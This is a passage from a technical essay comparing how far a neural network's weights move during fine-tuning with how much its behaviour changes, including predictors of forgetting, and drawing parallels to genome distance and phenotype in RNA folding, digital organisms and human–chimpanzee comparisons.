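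A function's share of parameter space depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn, which is another choice of measure. In this experiment, replacing a normal distribution with a uniform one made very little difference to the overall curve. It is less clear how far results from random networks apply to trained ones. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume informally that stochastic gradient descent is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training data. Even if that is right, the total space a function fills is different from how much the weights of one trained network can change without changing its function.

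### Few directions matter to any one test

For small steps from a trained network, one can count the directions that change its outputs. The network with seven inputs has 2,001 weights and 128 possible inputs. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of its output, before the final yes-or-no threshold, with one row per input and one column per weight. A small step $\delta$ in the weights changes the outputs by about $A\delta$. Since $A$ has only 128 rows, at least 1,873 independent directions leave all the outputs unchanged, to a first approximation.

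The same count works for a large model. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each scored by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For small steps, the scores depend on at most 1,000 of the eight billion independent directions in Llama 3.1 8B. A step in a random direction has, on average, about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those 1,000 directions. A short gradient step can change behaviour more than a long random one, because gradient descent follows directions that change the outputs on the training examples.

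The directions that don't matter to one test may matter to another, because different questions give $A$ different rows. This is the problem that *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) tries to solve when a network learns task B after task A. It adds a penalty to the loss for task B:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,\Delta_i^2$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how far weight $i$ has moved since the end of task A, $F_{ii}$ is its diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for task A, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The more strongly a weight affects the network's outputs on task A, the larger the penalty for moving it.

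Benjamin and colleagues compared EWC with a penalty on function change. They trained a network on eight versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each version. Ordinary training with Adam nearly wiped out performance on the first task. The function-change penalty kept 1,024 earlier examples, recorded the network's outputs on them, and penalised later changes in those outputs. It preserved performance on the first task better than either EWC or retraining on the same examples. But it did not beat Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises weight changes according to how much each weight had contributed to reducing the loss. So a penalty on parameter distance can protect behaviour well if it weights the parameters well enough.

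### The exchange rate changes during training

Benjamin and colleagues also compared plain L2 weight distance with function distance during ordinary training. They trained an image classifier with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and measured both distances between successive updates, between successive epochs (full passes through the training data), and from the starting point.

Early in training, a given weight change came with a larger change in the function than it did later. The ratio of function distance to weight distance then fell, and levelled off around epoch 60, at about the time the test error stopped improving. Both the weights and the function were still changing at that point. Measured from the start of training, the two distances had a clean positive relationship, though its slope changed over time. Between successive epochs, they were negatively correlated for most of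 training, so epochs with larger weight changes tended to have smaller function changes.

Some of these trends changed without batch normalization (which rescales a network's internal signals) and weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero), but the ratio still varied during training. A network trained on MNIST gave similar results. The same weight distance can therefore correspond to different amounts of behavioural change, even within a single run. This is a particular problem when comparing an early checkpoint with a late one.

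They found that distances in parameter space and function space disagreed even more between separate runs. Three networks with different random starting weights began far apart in parameter space and moved further apart as they learned. In function space, they started at almost the same point and followed nearly the same path until late in training. All three were trained on only 5,000 images and reached about 50% test accuracy.

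### Which distance predicts forgetting?

*RL's Razor* compares weight distances with behavioural distances as predictors of *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning. Retraining a language model hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues designed a small task called ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count. Many different output distributions are therefore equally correct, as is often true for language models.

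The network had hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. The researchers first trained it on 500 pictures of digits and 500 pictures of clothes from FashionMNIST, with an extra input that marked each picture's task. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes.

They fine-tuned with GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, and with supervised learning on three sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third set, the *oracle* labels, came from the always-correct distribution closest to the network's original outputs. By using 15 learning rates and different schedules, and saving checkpoints during training, they collected about 500 results per method. They then fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate predictor and reported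 $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Predictor | Kind of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL(before ‖ after) | Output probabilities | 0.96 |
| KL(after ‖ before) | Output probabilities | 0.93 |
| Total variation | Output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 | Weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm | Weights | 0.58 |
| L2 | Output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2 | Hidden-unit activity | 0.55 |
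| L1 | Hidden-unit activity | 0.52 |
| L1 | Weights | 0.34 |

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The *spectral norm* of a weight change is the largest factor by which the matrix of changes can stretch a vector. All the output distances come from the new task, the digits. The candidates did not include plain L2 weight distance, which other papers often report.

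The best predictors were behavioural, but L2 distance between outputs did no better than the better weight distances (the margins of error are ±0.02). L2 distance and KL divergence used the same outputs on the same images, so the choice of formula for behavioural distance made a bigger difference, from 0.56 to 0.96, than switching from L2 distance between outputs to a good weight distance.

The formulas differ in how they treat rare answers. Suppose one yes-or-no model's probability of "yes" falls from 0.5000 to 0.4901, and another's falls from 0.0100 to 0.0001. The L2 change is the same for both, but KL(before ‖ after) is more than 180 times larger for the second model. It is not known whether this difference explains the result. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger KL shift on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge.

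The score of the Fisher-weighted distance is also surprising because the Fisher matrix was computed on inputs from the old task. For small steps, half the squared Fisher length approximately equals the KL divergence on those inputs, so the distance should be an excellent predictor of how the network's behaviour on the clothing images changes. Many of the runs probably moved too far for that approximation to hold.

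The comparison also favours behavioural distances because it defines forgetting as a loss of behaviour. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) distinguishes researchers who equate forgetting with drift in the parameters from those who measure a decline in accuracy on earlier tasks. Under the parameter definition, weight distance would predict forgetting best by definition. The $R^2$ values therefore don't establish which distance best measures the size of untargeted change in general. The comparison is not circular, though, because the KL divergence is measured on digits and the forgetting on clothes.

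### Why the oracle labels matter

A high $R^2$ alone doesn't show that KL divergence has anything to do with the cause of forgetting. The oracle labels are a stronger test because they change the KL divergence on purpose. Let $p$ be the network's original distribution over answers for one image, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $q$ any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then, as Shenfeld and colleagues derive in their appendix,

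$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\ln p(S)$$

The last term is the minimum change needed to always be correct, and it is the same for every $q$. The other term is zero when $q$ equals $p(\cdot\mid S)$, which is the original distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the original network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The oracle gives each even digit 0.20, so its KL divergence from the original is 0.22 nats. Labelling all even digits 0 gives a divergence of 1.83 nats, although 0.22 is enough to get the parity right.

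Networks trained by supervised learning on the oracle labels forgot less than networks trained by reinforcement learning (RL). A network trained by supervised learning on an RL-trained network's answers also matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting. RL's advantage in these experiments therefore came from the distribution that the network learned, not from the algorithm itself. Labels close to a network's existing outputs also produce smaller gradients, so oracle training may have moved the weights less. Smaller weight changes are less likely to explain the reduced forgetting, though, because weight distance predicted forgetting poorly across the runs.

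The same equation shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. If the model samples its own answers and keeps only the correct ones, the remaining answers follow $p(\cdot\mid S)$, the nearest correct distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(after ‖ before). Neural networks do not generally satisfy those assumptions. The theorem also uses the opposite order of KL from their best predictor of forgetting, although both orders predicted it well.

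They tested the explanation by training a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on science questions. An RL method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. This suggests that GRPO differs from SFT because it learns from the model's own answers, not because it learns from mistakes.

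KL(before ‖ after) predicted forgetting less well across their language-model experiments, which also covered mathematics and tool use ($R^2$ = 0.71). They attribute this to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fitted curve average zero. That is weak support, because the errors of any least-squares curve with a constant term average zero, whatever their cause. Their table of rival predictors covers only the MNIST network, so it doesn't show whether weight distances would do better or worse in a language model.

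### Sparse updates and rounding

Another way to measure weight change is to count the weights that changed. Mukherjee and colleagues had argued that RL alters only a small part of a language model, while SFT alters nearly everything. That would explain why RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that in their experiments some weights stayed unchanged because of *bfloat16*, a number format that saves memory by storing few significant digits. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

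*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains why small updates disappear if training keeps only the bfloat16 weights. Bfloat16 has seven bits for the significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with the size of the number. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004 before it rounds to a different value. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update is about 13 times too small to do this.

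Many systems avoid this by keeping a float32 master copy, where small updates add up, and rounding it to bfloat16 when the model runs. Even so, few of the rounded weights change from one step to the next. In a GRPO run on a model with 1.5 billion weights, over 99.4% of them stayed the same at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 30-billion-weight model in five RL settings, and attributes it to the conversion to lower precision. In its comparison of formats, more weights changed in FP16 (2.4%), which has ten bits for the significant digits, than in bfloat16.

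The count is still evidence about the size of the updates, however. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after training, with a test designed for bfloat16. Between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed unchanged under RL, against typically 0.6% to 18.8% under SFT. This suggests that RL moved many weights by less than the rounding gap, but it does not show that RL confines its changes to a small subnetwork. The count would differ in a finer number format, even if the model behaved identically.

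### KL on the new task is a proxy

*RL's Razor* measures KL divergence on the new task the model is trained on, because nobody can list all its earlier tasks. The hope is that a model whose outputs change little on the new task will also change little elsewhere. This isn't guaranteed, because a network could process the new task separately from an old one, and its outputs on the old task could collapse while those on the new task stay the same.

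KL on the *old* task does give a guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the change in average reward on an earlier task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $B$ bounds the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in *tokens* (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time), and $\bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on that task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 100 tokens and an average divergence of 0.001 nats, the reward can change by at most 0.22. At 0.02 nats the limit reaches 1, which rules out nothing. The paper adds that holding down KL on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

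Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a practical substitute for the old data. When they prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document, it generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, while penalising KL divergence on the generated text. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. But the method needs spare capacity in the model. When they trained a network of six million weights on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on Spanish, its Spanish improved only at the expense of its English, even with the penalty.

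Tests of the new-task proxy in other language models have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues estimated KL(before ‖ after) from 100 examples per task. Across all their models, methods and datasets, it had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss on other tasks, so a linear fit accounts for only 27% of the variation in that loss. They also found cases where a larger KL divergence did not come with more forgetting.

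Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models to absorb new documents. One collection, KUP, contains invented news about changes in the world, and the other, BioASQ, contains biomedical texts. They correlated KL divergence on the training documents with the loss on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on a set of hard mathematics problems:

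| Documents | Model | Correlation with IFEval loss | Correlation with mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUP | Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| KUP | Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.1 8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| BioASQ | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations on BioASQ are negative, meaning that runs with more KL divergence tended to forget less. But each correlation is based on only six data points, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. BioASQ also generally caused less forgetting than KUP, so there was less forgetting to predict. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ordinary fine-tuning on BioASQ left the IFEval score unchanged at 85.25. The results are a reason to doubt that the law from the MNIST network holds everywhere, but they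 are not good evidence that the relationship reverses.

In their other results, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 25.4 points in mathematics after ordinary fine-tuning on KUP, but only 1.4 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Across the seven tests, the abilities that had gained most from the model's later stages of training tended to lose the most, with a correlation of 0.83 for this model and between 0.56 and 0.98 for the other three. Knowing how an ability had arisen therefore helped to predict its loss, and no single number for the whole model, such as a KL value, contains that information.

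### Weight distance as evidence of less forgetting

Researchers still use weight distance to support claims about forgetting. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that rewrites the training answers to suit the model and keeps its outputs close to those of the original. They report that SmolLM3-3B's weights moved an average relative L2 distance of 0.0458 from their starting values under RAFT, compared with 0.0524 under ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They present this 12.6% reduction as evidence that RAFT overwrites less knowledge, though they say weight distance isn't the only factor.

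This is the most favourable setting for L2, since both runs began from the same weights. The behavioural scores also rank the two methods in the same order as L2. On average over five subject areas, the IFEval score was 31.4 with RAFT and 24.9 with SFT, compared with 31.2 for the original model. On MS-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, the score was 66.8 with RAFT and 61.5 with SFT, compared with 68.0 for the original model. But with only two methods, a measure unrelated to forgetting would put them in the right order half the time.

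Including more methods would have made the comparison a harder test for distance measures. Li and colleagues also tested FAPM, which prunes the changes made by fine-tuning to protect earlier abilities. FAPM kept the IFEval score at 31.2, far better than SFT's, but its MS-Bench score of 59.2 was worse than SFT's. Because the two tests rank FAPM and SFT in opposite orders, no single distance, whether between weights or between outputs, could rank them correctly on both.

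## From genome change to phenotype change in organisms

An organism's DNA sequence is the counterpart of a network's weights. It is written in four letters, the bases A, C, G and T, so researchers can count exactly how many letters have changed. But the count depends on what they treat as a single change.

### Counting differences between genomes

The simplest measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Dividing it by the length gives the proportion $p$ of sites that differ. Over long periods $p$ understates the number of mutations, because a site can mutate more than once and can even return to its original base. Geneticists therefore estimate the number of *substitutions per site*, $d$. If every base is equally likely to change into each of the other three, then

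$$d=-\tfrac34\ln\!\left(1-\tfrac43\,p\right)$$

The correction hardly matters when 1.3% of sites differ, since $d$ is 1.31%, but when half of the sites differ, $d$ is 0.82 substitutions per site.

Insertions and deletions distort both measures. If ACGTACGTACGT loses its first letter and gains an A at the end, it becomes CGTACGTACGTA. The two sequences differ at all 12 positions, although only two changes occurred. Alignment programs insert gaps so that matching stretches line up, but someone must still decide whether a 1,000-base gap counts as one change or 1,000. Rearrangements raise the same question. An *inversion* turns a stretch of chromosome around without adding or removing anything. An inversion of 10,000 bases is one event, but in a random sequence a position-by-position comparison would show about 7,500 differences.

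Humans and chimpanzees are usually said to differ genetically by slightly more than 1%. According to The Scientist, several early methods all found the two species to be 98.7% genetically similar. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Control of Gene Expression in Eukaryotes* states that 96% of their DNA is identical. This figure is probably lower because it counts insertions and deletions as differences.

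With newer sequencing, the measured difference between two genomes depends much more on what is counted. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, sequenced six ape species almost completely, including repetitive regions that earlier comparisons had left out. They found that 12.5% to 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another species' genome or did not match it one to one. Gaps in the alignment affected 5 to 15 times as much sequence as single-base differences did. These ranges cover comparisons among all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, and include some sequence that is hard to align only because it is so repetitive. Still, the familiar 1% figure for humans and chimpanzees describes only the DNA that aligns well.

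Genome change can also be measured by counting events. Yoo and colleagues catalogued 1,140 inversions longer than 10,000 bases between species, far fewer than the millions of single-base differences. Only 632 were present in both copies of the chromosome in the animal they sequenced. The others probably vary among members of the same species, so the distance between two species also depends on which individuals one compares. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* therefore aligns eight human genome copies with twelve from other apes, so that a variant found in only some people is not mistaken for a difference between species.

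### RNA folding as a small genotype–phenotype map

None of these rules measures phenotype. Nobody can work out a whole animal's phenotype from its sequence, but a computer can do this for short strands of RNA. RNA is similar to DNA but uses the base U in place of T. A strand folds back on itself when some of its bases pair up, mainly C with G and A with U. The paired stretches are *stems* and the unpaired ones are *loops*. Here the genotype is the sequence, and the phenotype is the most stable pattern of pairs, or shape.

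*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* (Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues, 2014) compiles figures for three lengths of RNA. The shares of sequences that do not fold come from *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016).

| Length | Possible sequences | Sequences that do not fold | Shapes | Shapes needed to cover 95% of the folding sequences |
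|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 85% | 57 | 47% |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 65% | 431 | 23% |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 33% | 11,218 | 10% |

At length 20, an average of about 66 million sequences fold into each shape, but the distribution is strongly biased. The most common 10% of shapes account for 95% of the folding sequences, so each of them has, on average, well over a hundred times as many sequences as each of the rest. The random networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues were similarly biased towards a few simple functions.

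The bias seems to matter in nature too. RNA molecules of length 126 have about $10^{12}$ possible shapes, when the shapes are described coarsely. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, report that the 68 shapes found among natural molecules in a database of functional RNA are all among the 96 most common. Selection still had to favour those molecules, but it could only act on shapes that mutation produced often enough.

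### Why neighbouring genotypes often share a phenotype

The *neutral set* of a shape is all the sequences that fold into it. A sequence of 12 bases has 36 neighbours one mutation away, since each base can change into three others. The sequence's *mutational robustness* is the share of those neighbours that fold into the same shape as it does. The robustness of a shape is the average robustness of the sequences in its neutral set.

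To see how much robustness to expect by chance, Greenbury and colleagues compared the real map with one that assigned the same shapes to sequences at random, keeping every neutral set the same size. In the random map, a shape's robustness equals its frequency $f$, the fraction of all sequences that fold into it. Robustness in the real map was much higher, by several orders of magnitude for rare shapes, so neighbouring genotypes are far more likely to share a phenotype than they would be by chance. Greenbury and colleagues found the same in two simplified models of protein structure.

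Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose that a shape requires particular bases at $l$ of the $L$ positions in a sequence and leaves the others free. Its frequency and robustness $\rho$ are then

$$f=4^{-l},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{l}{L}=1+\frac{\log_4 f}{L}$$

With $L=12$ and $l=5$, only about one sequence in a thousand has the shape, but 21 of the 36 possible mutations to such a sequence leave the shape intact, compared with an average of 0.035 in the random map. Real RNA follows this pattern less strictly, but mutations in loops are much more likely to preserve the shape than mutations in stems. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, prove that the formula gives an upper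 bound on the robustness of a neutral set of a given size.

High robustness lets a population move through a neutral set one mutation at a time, changing its genome while its phenotype stays the same. It usually can't reach the whole set this way because some changes, such as turning a C–G pair into a G–C pair, take two mutations, and after the first the bases no longer pair. Partly for this reason, the neutral sets of the 57 shapes at length 12 together consist of 645 separate connected parts.

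Sequences become less likely to share a shape as more mutations separate them. For sequences of length 12, Greenbury and colleagues found that at seven mutations the average chance of keeping the same shape was below the random expectation. Genome distance is therefore informative over a short range. Two sequences one mutation apart may well share a shape, but knowing that they are eight apart rather than eleven does little to help predict whether they do.

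### Why a few mutations can reach most shapes

A short distance doesn't guarantee a similar phenotype either. Greenbury and colleagues could reach almost all 57 shapes within six mutations of a typical sequence of length 12. The reason is largely geometric. Martin and colleagues explain that the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, while the greatest distance between any two grows only linearly. About 913,000 sequences, or 5.4% of all sequences of length 12, lie within six mutations of any given one. These include most shapes because there are few shapes and their neutral sets are widely spread.

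When a mutation changes the shape, the new shape depends little on the old one and is more likely to be a common shape than a rare one. In the 2016 study, the chance that a mutation from a common shape of length 20 led to another given shape was roughly equal to that shape's overall frequency, except for some shapes that no single mutation could reach.

This map is simpler than an organism's because it treats two shapes as either the same or different. When side effects are counted this way, the loss of one pair counts as much as the collapse of the whole structure. An organism's traits can also change by degrees. A mouse can have a slightly longer femur, for example, and a measure of its phenotype has to register that.

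### A map explored with digital organisms

Researchers can study somewhat richer phenotypes in Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. In *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017) gave each program 100 instructions from a set of 26, which allows about $3\times10^{141}$ genotypes. They defined a program's phenotype as the set of logical operations, such as AND and OR, that it could perform. With nine operations, there are $2^9=512$ possible phenotypes.

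Working programs are too rare to study by random sampling. Of 1.5 billion random programs, only 1,000 could copy themselves, and none of these could perform any of the nine logical operations. Fortuna and colleagues therefore used the 1,000 programs to start 1,000 evolving populations, and rewarded the operations with extra processor time. Together the populations produced all 512 phenotypes, though only one population produced each of the two hardest.

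They then let programs with a known phenotype mutate for 1,000 steps, keeping only the mutations that preserved it. For every measured phenotype, they found pairs of programs that differed in all 100 instructions, the largest possible genome distance, but could still perform exactly the same operations. This is possible because the effect of an instruction depends on the others in the program, which geneticists call *epistasis*.

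In another set of walks, the researchers required programs to keep their original abilities but allowed them to gain new ones. Programs gained extra operations even though nothing in the procedure selected for them. Allowing these untargeted gains also made it easier to get from one program to another with the same required ability. For the most complex operation, two programs at their closest differed by an average of 18 instructions when gains were allowed, down from 25.5.

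Programs with more complex phenotypes were less robust (rank correlation −0.69). One mutation is therefore more likely to alter a complex program than a simple one, even though the genome distance is the same. It is less clear whether this holds for living organisms, because people designed Avida's instruction set and some of the robustness comes from giving programs more instructions than they need. The definition of phenotype also leaves out how fast a program copies itself, so two programs counted as having the same phenotype might still fare differently in competition.

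### Genome distance without a change in phenotype

Genome distance overstates side effects partly because neutral mutations can accumulate for as long as a lineage exists. Two populations may therefore drift far apart in sequence while the traits of interest stay the same.

Biologists use "neutral" in two senses. In RNA folding, a neutral mutation leaves the molecule's shape unchanged. In evolutionary theory, as Greenbury and colleagues point out, a mutation can be neutral even if it slightly changes the phenotype, as long as the effect on survival and reproduction is too small for selection to act on. A mutation that is neutral in this second sense may still cause the untargeted change one wants to detect. For example, if a breeder selects mice for some other trait, a small shift in skull shape is a side effect even if it makes no difference to their breeding success.

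*Hitchhiking* also adds distance. Organisms inherit DNA in long stretches, so when selection makes one variant more common, nearby variants on the chromosome become more common with it. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, gradually separates them. If it separates two sites 100,000 bases apart with a probability of 0.001 per generation, then after 200 generations a copy of the favoured variant has an 82% chance of never having been separated from its original neighbour. If selection has spread the variant through the whole population by then, most of the DNA originally around it has spread too.

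In a *selective sweep*, a favoured variant spreads through a population along with nearby variants, leaving a region of low diversity that geneticists can look for. Yoo and colleagues identified 143 candidate regions for complete sweeps and 86 for partial ones in the apes. A count of the differences in one of these regions would include both the favoured variant and the variants that spread with it, and the count alone cannot distinguish them.

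Some passengers affect the phenotype. If a variant for longer bones lies next to one that weakens the immune system, selection for longer bones can spread both. The weaker immunity is then a side effect of selection, although the favoured variant did not cause it. Breeders can sometimes remove such an effect by waiting for recombination to separate the two variants.

### Large effects from small genome changes

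Recombination can't separate the two effects when a single mutation causes both. This is called *pleiotropy*, and it can make genome distance badly understate side effects. In sickle-cell disease, changing one base in a genome of about three billion replaces the amino acid glutamic acid with valine in the β chain of haemoglobin. Greenbury and colleagues describe how this creates a sticky patch that lets haemoglobin molecules join into long fibres. The fibres deform red blood cells, which causes anaemia and blocked blood vessels. People with one copy of the mutation are usually healthy and have some protection against malaria.

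Pleiotropy may also explain some of the changes in the Longshanks mice. Their femur and humerus lengthened along with the tibia, as expected if some of the selected variants affect the growth of all the long bones.

In a model of development by the biologist Richard Dawkins, a single mutation can have a large effect on the phenotype. His *biomorphs* are branching figures that a computer draws from nine whole numbers, called genes. Eight genes set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching. When the ninth gene is 4, the program draws 15 lines and never uses the eighth gene, so six mutations can take the eighth gene from −3 to 3 without altering the figure. Raising the ninth gene to 5 takes one mutation and increases the number of lines to 31, though some may overlap. The eighth gene then affects the figure, so earlier neutral mutations can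 determine what a later mutation does.

Organisms have stretches of DNA with a somewhat similar role, called *regulatory* sequences, which control when, where and how strongly a gene is active. A mutation in one of them can change how a tissue grows without altering any protein.

*Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (King and Wilson, 1975) is the classic argument for the importance of mutations that affect gene regulation. King and Wilson compared human and chimpanzee proteins and DNA with the methods of the time and found them very similar, although the two species differ greatly in anatomy and way of life. They proposed that regulatory mutations account for the major biological differences.

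*Contrasting patterns of Organismal versus Molecular Evolution* (Carr, 2010) reproduces two further comparisons from King and Wilson's work that made the mismatch more striking. Humans and chimpanzees are closer genetically than some pairs of fruit-fly species that look identical. The human and chimpanzee branches had also undergone about the same amount of genetic change since they split, but King and Wilson judged that the human branch had undergone more biological change.

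These comparisons are good evidence that genome distance does not track visible difference, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the argument works by elimination. A 1.3% difference over three billion bases is still about 40 million sites, and nobody knows how many site differences it takes to produce a given difference in anatomy, so we can't say 40 million is too few. The comparison of phenotypes was also informal. It relied on humans and chimpanzees traditionally being placed in separate families, and no common scale exists for comparing their differences with those between two species of fly.

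Later work has supported a large role for regulation. Carroll reached that conclusion in *Evolution at Two Levels* (2005), thirty years after the original paper. In an experiment described in The Molecular Ecologist's *This is your brain on Human accelerated regulatory enhancer (HARE5)* (2015), mice given the human version of a regulatory sequence developed bigger brains. The researchers had not yet tested whether the mice also behaved differently.

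However, regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yoo and colleagues also list human-specific genes that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, such as *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. Each ape species they studied had gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than 1,000 genes relative to humans. A count of single-base differences in well-aligned DNA would miss most of these changes.

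### One genome, several phenotypes

The phenotype can also change while the genome stays the same. A neuron and a liver cell from one person carry almost identical DNA but use different genes. Siamese cats have a heat-sensitive version of an enzyme that makes pigment, so their fur is dark on the cooler parts of the body, such as the ears and paws, and pale elsewhere. A female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker, depending on what it eats. The phenotype $z$ therefore depends on both the genotype $g$ and the environment $e$, and the genotype–phenotype map is $z=\phi(g,e)$.

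Whether a mutation is neutral can also depend on the environment. An RNA strand folds when its change in free energy, $\Delta G=\Delta H-T\Delta S$, is negative, where $\Delta H$ is the change in heat content, $\Delta S$ the change in entropy and $T$ the absolute temperature. Suppose $\Delta H$ is −40 kcal/mol and $\Delta S$ is −0.12 kcal/mol per kelvin. The strand then stays folded up to about 60°C. A mutation that weakens the stem might change these values to −34 and −0.105, which lowers the limit to about 51°C. The mutation is neutral at 37°C, where both strands have the same shape, but not at 55°C, where only the original strand is still folded.

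## Measuring change in a network's behaviour

Two networks can behave alike on some inputs and differently on others, much as two RNA strands can have the same shape at one temperature but not at another. To measure how much training has changed a network's behaviour, one runs the old and new models on a panel of test inputs, compares their outputs on each input with a formula, and averages the results. The answer depends on the formula, but usually more on the panel.

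### Four ways to compare outputs

Let $p_i$ be the old model's probability distribution over answers to input $x_i$, let $q_i$ be the new model's, and let $N$ be the number of inputs. Four common measures are

$$\text{output L2}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_y\big(p_i(y)-q_i(y)\big)^2}$$

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max_y p_i(y)\neq\arg\max_y q_i(y)\big]$$

$$\text{total variation}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac12\sum_y\big|p_i(y)-q_i(y)\big|$$

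$$\text{average KL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves between answers. It is 0.1 if one answer loses 0.1 to another, and also 0.1 if a hundred answers each lose 0.001 and a hundred others each gain 0.001. Output L2 squares the differences, so it is 0.14 in the first case and only 0.014 in the second. As the earlier examples showed, KL responds strongly when a rare answer becomes much rarer or much more common.

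Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the most probable answer has changed. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, but a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.51 doesn't. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) says disagreement is particularly popular because it is simple and easy to interpret. It can also be measured from a model's answers alone, without access to its probabilities.

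Developers often report only the change in accuracy, but many predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of inputs on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. If the old and new models are both right 80% of the time, they may disagree on anything from none to 40% of the inputs. For this reason, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates *capability metrics* such as accuracy, which grade one model at a time, from *distance metrics*, which compare two models directly.

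The distance metrics don't always rank models in the same order. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 language models with 802 copies that had been compressed or perturbed in other ways. The disagreement rate, which is the share of tokens at which the model's top choice changed, was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. It was roughly proportional to the square root of the average KL, but the factor varied fourfold between models and texts. Among pairs of copies from different models and texts whose disagreement rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the higher rate had the smaller KL in 10.8% of pairs and the smaller total variation in 1.3%.

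Much of the trouble with KL comes from averaging. Suppose the KL is 0.01 nats at every token of one text, while in another text it is 1 nat at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Both texts average 0.01 nats, but in the first any top choice that was close may have changed, while in the second at most 1% of the top choices can have. On a single text with a single original model, KL ranked the copies almost perfectly. Felicio studied compression and warns that the results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

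None of these numbers measures whether a change is for the better. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a model with four billion weights, in two ways that gave the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on a set of mathematics problems. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Distance zero without the same behaviour

Two models can give identical outputs on the whole panel and still differ on inputs that nobody tried. Retzlaff and Stadler (2018), in *Phylogenetics beyond biology*, describe the general problem for distances that compare objects through some representation of them. For networks, the representation is the list of outputs on the panel:

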